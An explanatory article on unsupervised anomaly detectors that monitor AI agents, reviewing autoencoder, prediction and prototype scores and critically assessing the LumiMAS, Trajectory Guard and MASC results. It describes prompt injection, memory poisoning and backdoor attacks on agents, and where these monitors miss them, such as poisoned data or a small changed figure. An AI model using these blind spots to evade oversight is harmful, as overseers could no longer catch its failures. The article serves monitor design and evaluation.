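# Unsupervised anomaly detection for monitoring AI agents by reconstruction error and learned prototypes of normal behaviour

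## How a detector can learn normal behaviour without examples of failure

In statistics and machine learning, anomaly detection means finding observations that depart from an established pattern. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, and engineers use it to catch machines that are about to break. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built anomaly detectors for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a company's database.

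An AI agent can fail silently, without the surrounding software reporting an error. For example, it may misread a file early on, base the rest of its work on the mistake and return a tidy but wrong answer. One way to catch silent failures, in principle without any examples of them, is to fit a model to runs that went well. The model then gives each new step or run an anomaly score, which rises the further the step or run is from what the model learned. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

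### What a run records, and why labels are scarce

A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one attempt at a task. It starts with the user's query, followed by the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Each entry is a step. Wrappers and tracing hooks in the agent's software record these steps while the agent works. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records. Most logging systems keep the inputs and results of each operation, and many add timestamps, delays, costs and counts of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They record the agent's stated reasons for acting, and the permissions it acted under, less consistently. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also save its activations, the vectors of values that the model computes at each layer as it processes text.

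A detector needs all of this data as numbers. Timings and token counts are already numeric, but text has to be converted, usually into an embedding, which is a vector that represents a message or a step so that similar contents lie close together. Below, x is such a vector.

To train a classifier as a monitor, people must first mark individual steps as good or bad, which is slow. A wrong step often looks fine until its consequences appear many steps later, so the labeller has to follow the whole run and understand the task. Labelling whole runs takes much less work, particularly when a test suite can decide whether the task succeeded, but it doesn't show where a run went wrong. Labels can also become outdated. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, lists scarce labels and log formats that change with the software among the field's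 standing problems.

Even a large labelling budget would not provide examples of every kind of failure. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that labelled anomalies are usually too few to cover all the ways of being anomalous. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains that anomalies need not resemble one another as normal cases do. A classifier trained on last month's failures may therefore miss new kinds.

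In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* (1995), Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues tried to predict electric motor failures from the current the motors draw. They first trained ordinary classifiers on data from one motor, both healthy and with three kinds of fault. The classifiers were right 92% to 100% of the time on new data from that motor, but the best of them was right only 55% of the time on a second motor, about as good as guessing. The team therefore stopped using fault labels and fitted a separate model of healthy running to each motor.

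Most agent monitors still do not learn a model of normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues class nine studies as execution anomaly detection, and in six of them language models or analytical agents judge the run against its task, a specification or a safety requirement.

### Reconstruction error

Ruff and colleagues write p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal behaviour and call x anomalous when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small threshold τ. The approach depends heavily on their assumption that normal data are concentrated in a bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere. The density p⁺ is unknown for agent runs, and a few thousand examples are far too few to estimate it in hundreds of dimensions. Practical detectors therefore compute a simpler score that should be high where the density is low.

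One such quantity comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter vector and then rebuilds the input from it. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds normal examples well. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The detector compresses each input into a short code that can't hold every detail, so training on normal examples teaches it to keep the regularities they share. It should do poorly at reconstructing an input that lacks those regularities.

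Petsche and colleagues fitted this model to their healthy motors. A typical network took in 319 numbers describing the current, compressed them through 20 hidden units, and output 319 numbers. They installed the system at three sites and had seen one real failure by the time they wrote the paper, a clogged filter on a water pump. The average daily score rose from less than one standard deviation above the training mean to more than twenty. One failure is a limited test, but the increase was large. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) independently arrived at the same idea that year in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*.

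It is hard to decide how much the network should compress its input. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. With no compression, the network can simply copy its input, so every input, however strange, gets a reconstruction error of zero. If the network compresses every input to the same constant value, the best it can do is output the average of the training data. The useful setting lies somewhere in between, and there is no direct way to find it without labelled failures.

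### Prediction residual

An autoencoder that processes the steps of a run one by one ignores their order. A call that issues a refund is normal after the agent has looked up the purchase but alarming before then. Ruff and colleagues, in the 2020 review, call such cases contextual anomalies, where each value falls in the normal range but is abnormal for that place or time.

To catch them, a model can read the history x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and predict the next step. The prediction residual is the squared distance between the prediction x̂ₜ and the step xₜ that then occurred:

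sₜ = ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions. The model predicts (0.8, 0.6), and the actual step has the embedding (0, 1). The differences are 0.8 and −0.4, their squares are 0.64 and 0.16, and the residual is their sum, 0.80. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between them is at most 4, and 0.80 is a moderate error. Whether it should raise an alarm depends on how large the residuals are in ordinary runs.

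*DeepLog* (2017), by Du, Li and colleagues, is the best-known example from software. It treats a system log as a language with a small vocabulary. Each log entry is reduced to its fixed text, the "log key", so that "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". A recurrent neural network takes the last ten keys and assigns a probability to every possible next key. The actual next key counts as normal if it is among the nine most probable. Other networks predict the next values of the numbers inside entries, such as elapsed times, and DeepLog scores the squared error, as in the formula above.

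Allowing nine candidates lets the detector accept several different next steps as normal, although nine is a large share of the 29 distinct keys in the main data set. Squared error handles such cases badly. Suppose half of all normal runs continue with a step at (1, 0) and half with one at (0, 1). The prediction with the smallest average squared error is (0.5, 0.5), a step that never happens, and both normal steps get a squared error of 0.5. Detectors that predict embeddings have the same problem with agents, because agents write free text and there is no fixed list of possible entries to rank.

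### Distance to a prototype

The remaining family of scores needs no rebuilding and no forecasting. It takes a prototype c, a vector that stands for the centre of normal behaviour, and measures how far a new vector z lies from it. The simplest prototype is the average of the normal embeddings. There are several ways to measure the distance:

- Euclidean: ‖z − c‖², usually left squared.
- Cosine: 1 − (z · c) / (‖z‖ ‖c‖), which ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares only their directions.
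- Mahalanobis: √((z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

If the prototype is (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example and the new step is (0, 1), the squared Euclidean distance is again 0.80 and the cosine distance is 0.40. For vectors of length 1, the former is always twice the latter, so the two give the same ranking. Mahalanobis distance can give a different ranking because it accounts for the spread of normal data. Suppose normal steps have a standard deviation of 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, with no correlation. The deviation of 0.8 in the first coordinate is then two standard deviations, and the deviation of 0.4 in the second is four, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 + 16 = 20. The second coordinate now contributes most of the distance, whereas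 the first contributed most of the Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of Σ. With fewer normal examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the builder has to simplify it, for example by ignoring the correlations.

A fixed average is a crude description of a cloud of points. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, looked instead for the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal data. Their method chooses a centre a, a radius R and an overshoot ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each example, so as to minimise

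R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ

The constant C sets how heavily the fit penalises examples left outside the sphere. Anything outside the sphere counts as an outlier. Normal data rarely form a sphere, so Tax and Duin also used kernel functions, which in effect bend the space before the sphere is fitted.

Deep SVDD, the method of Ruff and colleagues in their 2018 paper, replaces the kernel with a neural network φ whose weights W are learned. In its simpler form, training minimises the average squared distance of the normal examples from the centre, plus a penalty on large weights:

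(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The anomaly score of a new input is then ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖², where W* are the trained weights. Deep SVDD trains directly for a tight cluster of normal examples, whereas an autoencoder learns to compress, which the builder hopes will also separate normal from abnormal.

A network trained to place normal runs close to a centre, c, can reach zero loss without learning what those runs have in common. If all its weights are zero, it sends every input to the same point. If training can also move c to that point, every run scores zero, whether good or bad. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. To prevent it, they pass the training data through the untrained network, average the outputs, and fix c at that average. They also remove the bias terms, constants added inside each layer, because these alone can let a network output the same value for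 every input. *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) still describes optimising the centre jointly with the weights, which permits the collapse. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) is among the recent work that builds on Ruff and colleagues' method.

### From steps to a whole run

The detector computes one residual per step, but an operator often wants one verdict per run. Averaging the residuals is natural, but it can hide a single disastrous step among forty good ones. Taking the maximum keeps that step visible, though one noisy residual can then determine the verdict.

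*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) compared ways of summarising a detector's errors, including the maximum and the mean, on 28,982 five-second traffic scenes of up to seven vehicles. The scenes had no labels for danger, so the study checked each summary against physical warning signs. The maximum correlated at 0.31 with how often vehicles closed in harshly on one another, and the mean at 0.09. For sideways drift, the mean had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16 against 0.14. All these correlations are weak, and results from cars may not apply to language models. Still, the choice of summary changed the result a good deal, and papers on agents often give it only a line.

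### Unsupervised and one-class training

In this literature, "unsupervised" refers to two kinds of training. Strictly unsupervised training uses everything the system has recorded, including failures, and relies on failures being rare. One-class training uses only examples that someone believes are normal.

In *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (2002), Hawkins, He and colleagues trained autoencoders on unlabelled network connections, including intrusions, and ranked every connection by reconstruction error. For web traffic, the top 1% of the ranking contained all 2,211 intrusions. But the setting favoured the method, because the team followed earlier work in using a subset of the data in which attacks made up only about 0.5%. Attacks made up 80% of the original data, too many to count as outliers, and an autoencoder trained on all of it would have learned them as normal.

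DeepLog is a one-class method, and so are most of the agent monitors that their builders call unsupervised. One-class methods still need labels, because they train only on data known to be normal. Du and colleagues could train DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions of a distributed file system because experts on that system had already labelled the data. For agents, the usual substitute is to keep the runs that passed the tests or reached the right answer. Checking outcomes takes far less work than labelling steps, but it is still supervision, and it lets in runs that reached the right answer through bad steps.

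Deep SVDD also has a soft-boundary version for training data that may include some failures. A parameter ν caps the share of training examples that may fall outside the sphere, so a builder who suspects that 5% of the runs are bad can set ν to 0.05. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) contrasts this version with the simpler one given above, which assumes the training data is normal. Known failures can also help. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, the journal version of their method, use negative examples to tighten the sphere, though a detector trained this way relies on failure labels.

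### Setting the threshold

Normal runs are enough to set the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The developer scores a set of normal runs that were not used in training and takes a high quantile of those scores as the threshold. With 200 such runs and the 95% quantile, ten lie above the threshold, and about 5% of future normal runs should raise a false alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, corrects the quantile for the size of the sample. Training runs would make the threshold too low, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. The sample must also be large, because at the 99% quantile only two of the 200 runs lie above the threshold, and a single odd run can shift it noticeably.

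There are other ways to set the threshold. Du and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to DeepLog's squared errors on held-out normal data and flagged anything outside its 98%, 99% or 99.9% interval. Petsche and colleagues were more cautious and classed a motor as bad only when more than five of its last ten readings scored over five standard deviations above the training mean. Lyu and colleagues, whose traffic data was not sorted into normal and abnormal scenes, assumed that 10%, 15% or 20% of scenes were outliers and set the threshold to match. Their rule flags some scenes even when the data contains no anomalies.

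A threshold set on step scores can flag a much larger share of normal runs than of normal steps. If 1% of normal steps exceed it and the steps are independent, about 40% of normal 50-step runs will contain at least one flagged step. A builder who wants few false alarms per run has to set the threshold at a quantile of run scores instead.

Normal data is enough to set a detector's false alarm rate, but not its miss rate. As Tax and Duin noted in 1999, the training set can be used to estimate what share of normal cases will fall outside the sphere, but estimating what share of outliers will fall inside it requires assumptions about the outliers. A failure that closely resembles a normal run gets a low anomaly score, so the detector misses it.

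Even the false-alarm rate holds only while normal behaviour does not change. Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, where many kinds of entry appear only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, it flagged 40.1% of the normal entries that followed. Updating the model on each false alarm reduced this to 1.7%, but this required labels, which they assumed would come from a user who reports every false alarm.

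### Measuring how well a detector works

Evaluating a detector requires known failures, even if it was trained without any. DeepLog's results on the file-system logs show how the usual measures are related. Du and colleagues report 833 false alarms and 619 misses, and the other counts can be calculated from these.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal sessions | 14,581 | 619 | 15,200 |
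| Normal sessions | 833 | 552,533 | 553,366 |

The detector's recall, the share of real failures it flags, is 95.9% (14,581 out of 15,200). Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real failures, is 94.6% (14,581 out of 15,414). Its false positive rate, the share of normal cases it wrongly flags, is 0.15% (833 out of 553,366).

Unlike recall and false positive rate, precision depends on how common failures are. If DeepLog's recall and false positive rate stayed the same but abnormal sessions were ten times rarer, its precision would drop to about 64%. If they were a hundred times rarer, it would drop to about 15%, and roughly six alarms in seven would be false. Many test sets for agents contain a far higher proportion of failures than a working deployment would, so precision measured on them will be higher than an operator would see.

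AUROC measures how well a detector ranks failures above normal runs, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked failure scores higher than a randomly picked normal run, with ties counting half. Suppose three normal runs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.3 and 0.8. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not change with the share of failures in the test set. But it can make a detector look better than it is in practice, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 may still catch few failures at the very low false positive rates an operator would tolerate.

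Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which requires a threshold. If the threshold came from a quantile of normal scores, the reported F1 estimates what a user would get on similar data. Some researchers instead choose the threshold, the embedding model or the layer of activations that gives the best F1 on the labelled test set. The published F1 then depends on labelled failures, even though the detector may never have trained on one.

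## LumiMAS and Trajectory Guard, which reconstruct the record of a run

Two recent systems turn the record of a run into a sequence of vectors and train an autoencoder to reconstruct that sequence. LumiMAS monitors applications in which several agents pass work to one another. Trajectory Guard checks whether an agent's plan is coherent and suits the task. Both train only on runs their builders took to be normal, but use labelled failures to set the detection threshold.

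### How LumiMAS turns a run into numbers

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) begins with a logging layer that records a fixed set of events: the application starting or ending, an agent starting or finishing, an agent calling its language model or a tool, and errors. It also records details of each event, such as the input, output, duration and token counts of a language-model call. Most agent platforms can supply this information, so the logger is not tied to one of them.

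The logs yield two descriptions of each run. The first is a sequence with one vector of 35 numbers per agent, so a run by three agents becomes three vectors. The numbers include the total duration, the longest pause between iterations, the tokens used, the number of failed tool calls and the number of times the word "Error" appears in the agent's output. The second covers what the agents wrote. A small public embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts each output of the language model into a vector of 384 numbers, which gives a sequence with one vector per call.

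Solomon and colleagues train a separate LSTM (long short-term memory) autoencoder on each of the two descriptions. An LSTM processes a sequence item by item and carries information forward, so the order of the items affects the result. The encoder compresses the sequence into a short latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the sequence from it. The anomaly score is the mean squared error between the rebuilt sequence and the original.

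A third autoencoder, without recurrent layers, takes the latent vectors of the first two, joined end to end, and compresses and rebuilds them. In the trip-planning application, the joined vector has 96 numbers, 64 from the execution features and 32 from the text, which the third autoencoder compresses to 80. Its score measures how unusual the joined vector is. The score leaves out the errors of the first two autoencoders, so a run that they rebuild badly can still score low if its joined vector looks ordinary.

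The team chose the sizes of these networks by minimising the reconstruction error on held-out benign logs. This requires no failed runs, but it favours networks that compress weakly, which makes abnormal runs easy to reconstruct too. In five of the eleven published settings, the third autoencoder's code is at least as long as its input, so its shape does not prevent it from copying the input.

### Where the labels come in

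The team recorded over 2,000 benign runs of each of seven applications, five built on the agent platform CrewAI and two on LangGraph. The applications include trip planners, a tool that writes Instagram posts and one that analyses home inspection reports. Each application had a test set of 100 benign and 100 failing logs, and a separate validation set with the same mix.

Most of the failures were attacks the team staged. To produce two others, hallucination and bias, the team built applications around public question sets with known answers. In HalluCheck, one agent answers a question about a passage, a second checks the answer against the passage, and a third guesses the question from the answer. A run counts as a hallucination or as benign depending on how closely the agents' output matches the answer key, and the team left out uncertain cases that fell in a margin between the two. Real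 failures would include such cases, which are probably harder to detect.

Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders without any failures, but they set each alarm threshold at the value that gave the best F1 on the validation set. The alarm rule therefore depended on the 100 labelled failures that made up half of that set.

This rule also tends to set the threshold low. On a test set that is half failures, a monitor that flags every run has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. When a detector can barely tell good runs from bad, the best F1 on the validation set comes from flagging most runs. F1 can also look good when the detector ranks runs poorly. In *MAADBench* (2026), a comparison of many detectors, a plain autoencoder beat random scoring on F1, but its AUROC was not significantly better than random (p = 0.144).

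### Results by type of failure

The main comparison covers seven failure scenarios on the five CrewAI applications, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini running the agents. One baseline uses a language model, GPT-4o, as a judge. It receives each agent's input and output and a prompt that lists the types of failure to look for.

Guo, Yuan and Wu (2021) designed another baseline, *LogBERT*, for ordinary software logs. Like DeepLog, it works on the fixed text of each entry, but it hides some entries and predicts them from the entries on both sides. Training also pulls the vector for each whole log towards the centre of the vectors for normal logs. LogBERT flags a log as anomalous when too many of the hidden entries are not among the candidates it predicted as most probable.

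On logs from a distributed file system, LogBERT had an F1 of 0.82. Masked prediction alone gave 0.78, and distance to the centre alone gave 0.05. The centre is the average of the network's outputs, so the 0.05 may be due to the collapse that Ruff and colleagues warned of. Guo and colleagues also reran DeepLog on file-system logs and measured a recall of 69%, compared with the 96% reported in DeepLog's own paper.

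For LumiMAS, Solomon and colleagues trained LogBERT on the sequence of events in each log, without the agents' texts. The table gives the accuracy of each method on the balanced test sets, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Failure | Execution features | Text | Combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.547 |
| Direct prompt injection (mean of three attacks) | 0.713 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.705 |
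| Hallucination | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.506 | 0.574 |
| Bias | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.508 | 0.907 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.797 |

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In this test, a web page lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another. This makes the run longer and more repetitive, which shows up in any count of steps or tokens, and all four trained detectors scored above 0.9. An injected page that made the agent change a single figure in its answer would leave far less to detect.

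The three direct injections, in which the attacker alters the prompt, follow the same pattern. One forced the language model to answer in a format that the agent software could not parse, which wasted time and tokens. The combined detector caught every such run, with an accuracy of 0.881. Its accuracy was 0.823 when the prompt contained misinformation, and 0.702 for a backdoor that changed an agent's behaviour depending on a condition such as its name.

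Biased runs look much like unbiased ones. The agents in BiasCheck answer multiple-choice questions, and a stereotyped choice takes about as long to write as a correct one. The combined detector's accuracy of 0.664 is far below the judge's 0.907, and its F1 of 0.661 is slightly below the F1 from flagging every run.

The memory-poisoning attack put false information into the database that the agents search, so the agents did their usual work on bad data. The combined detector flagged 65% of the benign runs. Its accuracy was 0.477, with a standard deviation of 0.068 over five training runs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The text autoencoder reached 0.715 on its own, so combining it with the execution features lost a usable signal. In this application, the third autoencoder had a 96-number code for a 96-number input. The lack of compression may have contributed, but it can't be the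 whole explanation, because the HalluCheck version compressed even less and gave the best hallucination result.

Solomon and colleagues then combined the execution features and the text as input to a single autoencoder. Accuracy in detecting memory poisoning rose to 0.719, but accuracy in detecting hallucination fell from 0.765 to 0.677.

### Averages, judges and speed

Across the seven scenarios, the combined detector had an average accuracy of 0.750, a recall of 0.768 and a false positive rate of 0.267, so more than a quarter of normal runs would raise an alarm. Averaging the published figures for the GPT-4o judge gives a higher recall (0.815) but also a higher false positive rate (0.403).

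The results give little support to Solomon and colleagues' description of the combined detector as the most stable of their three. The text autoencoder alone has an average accuracy of 0.771, with higher recall (0.788) and a lower false positive rate (0.245) than the combined detector. The version that joins the inputs early has an average accuracy of 0.793. The combined detector falls behind the text autoencoder because of the memory poisoning scenario. Without it, the combined detector is slightly ahead, at 0.796 against 0.781.

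The advantage in speed is much clearer. The combined detector averaged 0.057 seconds per decision, against 8.4 seconds for the judge, and needed no paid calls to a language model.

The comparison of accuracy favours the autoencoders, because their thresholds were fitted to labelled failures while the judge worked from a prompt. The judge, GPT-4o, also dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. Even the smaller GPT-4o mini did better on memory poisoning, scoring 0.858 with the same prompt.

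LumiMAS can also send its alarms to a language-model agent that assigns each one to a type of failure or dismisses it as benign. The paper reports that this step cuts the false positive rate by about 60% with a slight loss of recall. In this test, the combined detector's average false positive rate fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.68, which is more than a slight loss. The average decision time rose to about ten seconds, longer than the judge takes alone, although in ordinary use there would be fewer alarms to check.

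Results also depend on the model that runs the agents. With OpenAI's o3-mini instead of GPT-4o mini, the combined detector's accuracy fell to 0.605 on hallucination and rose to 0.730 on memory poisoning. Solomon and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's shorter reasoning cycles gave the detector less text to work with. On LangGraph, the combined detector scored 0.990 on a story generator fed with misinformation, but only 0.680 on a trip planner under the same kind of attack. On the trip planner, the text autoencoder scored 0.895 and the judge 0.950. Operators therefore have to test the detectors on their own applications and retrain them after some changes, such as the addition of a new tool.

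### Why averaging the steps of a plan fails

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried standard detectors on agents' plans. He converted each step of a plan into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and passed the average to three methods that learn what normal vectors look like. The best was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Its F1 was 0.69 (precision 0.86, recall 0.57). A one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, two older outlier detectors, scored 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every plan in the test set would have given an F1 of about 0.63.

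Averaging dilutes a bad step. Adding one bad step to nine good ones moves the average by a tenth of the gap between the bad step and the old average, so the squared distance it moves is only a hundredth of the squared gap. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so it hides contextual anomalies such as a premature refund.

The second attempt used the task as well as the plan. Advani fine-tuned an embedding model to place each task close to its own plan and far from the plans for other tasks. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the tuned model still ignored the plan's structure and did not transfer well between plans written in different formats.

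### How Trajectory Guard compares a plan with its task

The final design, which Advani calls a Siamese recurrent autoencoder, has two branches. The first projects the embedding of the task to a vector of 128 numbers, vₜ. The second passes the steps of the plan through a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and summarises them in another vector, vₛ. A decoder then rebuilds the steps from vₛ. Because vₛ also has 128 numbers, the distance between the two vectors can measure how well the plan suits the task.

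The training loss adds two terms:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction

The reconstruction term is the mean squared error of the rebuilt steps, as in LumiMAS. It trains the network on how normal plans are composed and ordered. The contrastive term works on a task, its own plan and the plan for some other task, with summary vₛ′. In its standard form, with Advani's margin of 1, it is

L_contrastive = max(0, d(vₜ, vₛ) − d(vₜ, vₛ′) + 1)

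where d is a distance. The loss is zero once the wrong plan lies at least 1 further from the task than the right one. If the right plan is at a distance of 0.4 and the wrong one at 1.1, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes them further apart.

The mismatched plans require no extra data collection or labelled failures, because training processes 16 tasks at a time and uses the plans of the other 15 as wrong answers for each task. Most of these mismatches are crude, though. A network can learn from topic alone that a plan about playing music doesn't fit a phone-contract task.

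On a balanced validation set, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive term alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone and 0.92 with both. Advani gives no formula for scoring a new plan. The training loss can't be used unchanged, because a new plan comes without a mismatched partner. A natural choice would be a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the distance between vₜ and vₛ.

Advani also chose the threshold by F1 on the validation set. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the failures in that set from good plans, so no human had to label them. They were still labelled examples of failure, of the same kind as those in the main test.

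### Results on synthetic and external failures

Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 plans from two collections, Galileo and AgentAlign, and held out 1,000 good plans and 836 corrupted ones for the main test. Its F1 was 0.88 on the Galileo plans, 0.94 on the AgentAlign plans and 0.92 overall. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the good plans. Among the language-model judges, Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 did slightly better (0.95), GPT-4o mini did equally well, and two others did worse.

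Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per plan on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. The judges that Advani called over the internet took between 557 and 735 milliseconds. Trajectory Guard's speed could let a system check every plan before the agent acts on it.

Its F1 falls from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. It compresses every plan into 128 numbers, so long but valid plans have higher reconstruction errors and cause false alarms.

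Advani also tested the detector on failures from two outside datasets. Recall was 0.86 on 3,802 cases from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of runs by multi-agent systems. But neither set includes normal runs, so the tests don't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on both. Plans from these datasets may also score high because their tools and wording differ from those in the training data. Testing successful runs from the same sources would show whether the detector responds to the failure or to the unfamiliar format.

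The RAS-Eval cases that Advani presents as real-world failures were built from attack templates. In *RAS-Eval*, Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025) wrote 58 groups of templates for 29 tools and combined them systematically over the tool calls in 80 test tasks. A task that uses n tools can yield up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attacks, which is 63 for three tools. Many of the 3,802 cases are therefore close variants of one another, so they provide much less independent evidence for the recall of 0.86 than the same number of unrelated cases would.

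### What the synthetic failures leave untested

To make the corrupted plans, Advani told GPT-5 to add one, two or three steps that were "syntactically plausible but semantically wrong". In one telecom example, the steps in the good plan are to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a landline. The corrupted version also includes steps to search for new applications to download and check for scheduled tower maintenance.

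Agents can also fail without adding an irrelevant step, for example by leaving out a necessary step, entering the wrong account number, or misreading a file and then working consistently from the mistake. Adding irrelevant steps also makes the corrupted plans longer than the originals, and reconstruction error rises with length even for valid plans, so some of the measured accuracy could come from the difference in length. One way to test this would be to add one to three sensible steps to good plans and count the false alarms.

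The style of the added steps may also help the detector, because GPT-5 wrote them while the plans around them came from other sources. Advani acknowledges that relying on synthetic failures risks circularity and offers the external test sets as a partial remedy, but they are a weak one because they contain no normal runs.

The good plans also have problems. Bhavsar (2025), in *Launching Agent Leaderboard v2*, explains that the Galileo scenarios are synthetic and combine tools and customer personas that Anthropic's Claude generated. Each scenario pairs a customer's opening message with five to eight goals. The steps in Advani's telecom example, such as "Upgrade wife Sarah's iPhone", look more like these goals than like actions an agent took. If they are goals, matching a plan to its task means matching a customer's wishes to the message that states them, which is much easier than checking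 an agent's work.

The AgentAlign plans do at least consist of tool calls. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, had the language model Mistral-Large carry out harmless requests in a simulated environment, and added 4,010 examples from two public data sets. They removed the requests that the model wrongly refused, but a run in which it did the task badly could have stayed in the data as a good plan.

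### A well-formed plan for the wrong task

A plan can be well formed and still be wrong for the task. Suppose a user asks for a week in Rome and the agents produce a sensible itinerary for Lisbon. LumiMAS would probably miss the mistake if the run took the usual time, called the usual tools and ended with the usual kind of text. The only information its autoencoders receive about the request is its length, a rough measure of its complexity and whatever the agents repeat of it in their own outputs. If the training runs include trips to many cities, an itinerary for Lisbon looks as normal as one for Rome. Solomon and colleagues say that LumiMAS does not explicitly model failures to verify that a task is complete and correct.

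Trajectory Guard compares the plan with the request, so it could catch the trip to Lisbon. Its training best prepares it to catch large mismatches, because the wrong plans it learns from are plans for other tasks that happen to be in the same batch. If a customer has two bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, the plan differs from the correct one only by a reference number, so the two embeddings may be nearly identical.

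Advani's results don't settle how well this comparison works, because every corrupted plan in the main test was a good plan with extra steps, and none was a coherent plan for another task. A direct test would pair each task with the intact plan for a similar task, and measure how often the detector raises an alarm as the two tasks become more alike.

Even a plan that fits the task can lead to a wrong result if the data is false. Trajectory Guard processes the actions in a plan but not the results that the tools return, so a poisoned database would change its score only if the agent changed its plan in response. LumiMAS's text autoencoder processes what the agents write after reading the false records. It caught 71% of the poisoned runs but also flagged 28% of the benign ones.

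## MASC, which predicts the next step and learns a prototype

*Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MASC, which is designed for teams of language-model agents that take turns. MASC scores each step as soon as an agent produces it, so that a bad step can be corrected before other agents build on it. LumiMAS, by comparison, scores the record of a run, and Trajectory Guard scores a plan as a whole. MASC bases its score on a prediction residual and a learned prototype, and a high score triggers a rewrite of the step.

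Their main concern is that mistakes spread from one agent to others. In a preliminary test, they attacked the prompt of one randomly chosen agent so that it gave a misleading answer. The agent team's accuracy fell most on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, where it dropped by 51.9 points.

The MASC paper also argues that a detector has to know what came before a step. As evidence, it reports that in one set of runs the average normal step and the average faulty step had embeddings only 0.25 apart, while the distance among normal steps was 1.45. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two groups with similar averages can still differ clearly in one direction. One of the paper's baselines, a classifier that receives single steps without history, reached an AUROC of 0.729 on half of the benchmark. A single step therefore contains a good deal of information, though history may well help.

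### From text to a predicted step

MASC starts from the user's query, a description of each agent's role and the outputs so far. It uses the same small embedding model as LumiMAS, which turns each text into 384 numbers. For each past step j, it joins the embedding of the agent's role, rⱼ, to the embedding of its output, Oⱼ:

hⱼ = rⱼ ‖ Embed(Oⱼ)

Here ‖ means joining vectors end to end, so hⱼ has 768 numbers, half describing the agent that acted and half describing what it produced.

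Two trained linear layers convert the query and the past steps to the width that a language model accepts. MASC then feeds the resulting vectors, q̃ and h̃ⱼ, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, as a sequence. A third trained layer, f_θ, converts the model's output into a prediction of the next step:

x̂ₜ = f_θ(LLM(q̃, h̃₁, …, h̃ₜ₋₁))

The observed step xₜ is hₜ, computed after the agent has acted. The prediction for the first step depends only on the query. Training never changes Llama's weights, so it takes far less computation, but the layer f_θ alone still has about 3.1 million weights (4,096 × 768).

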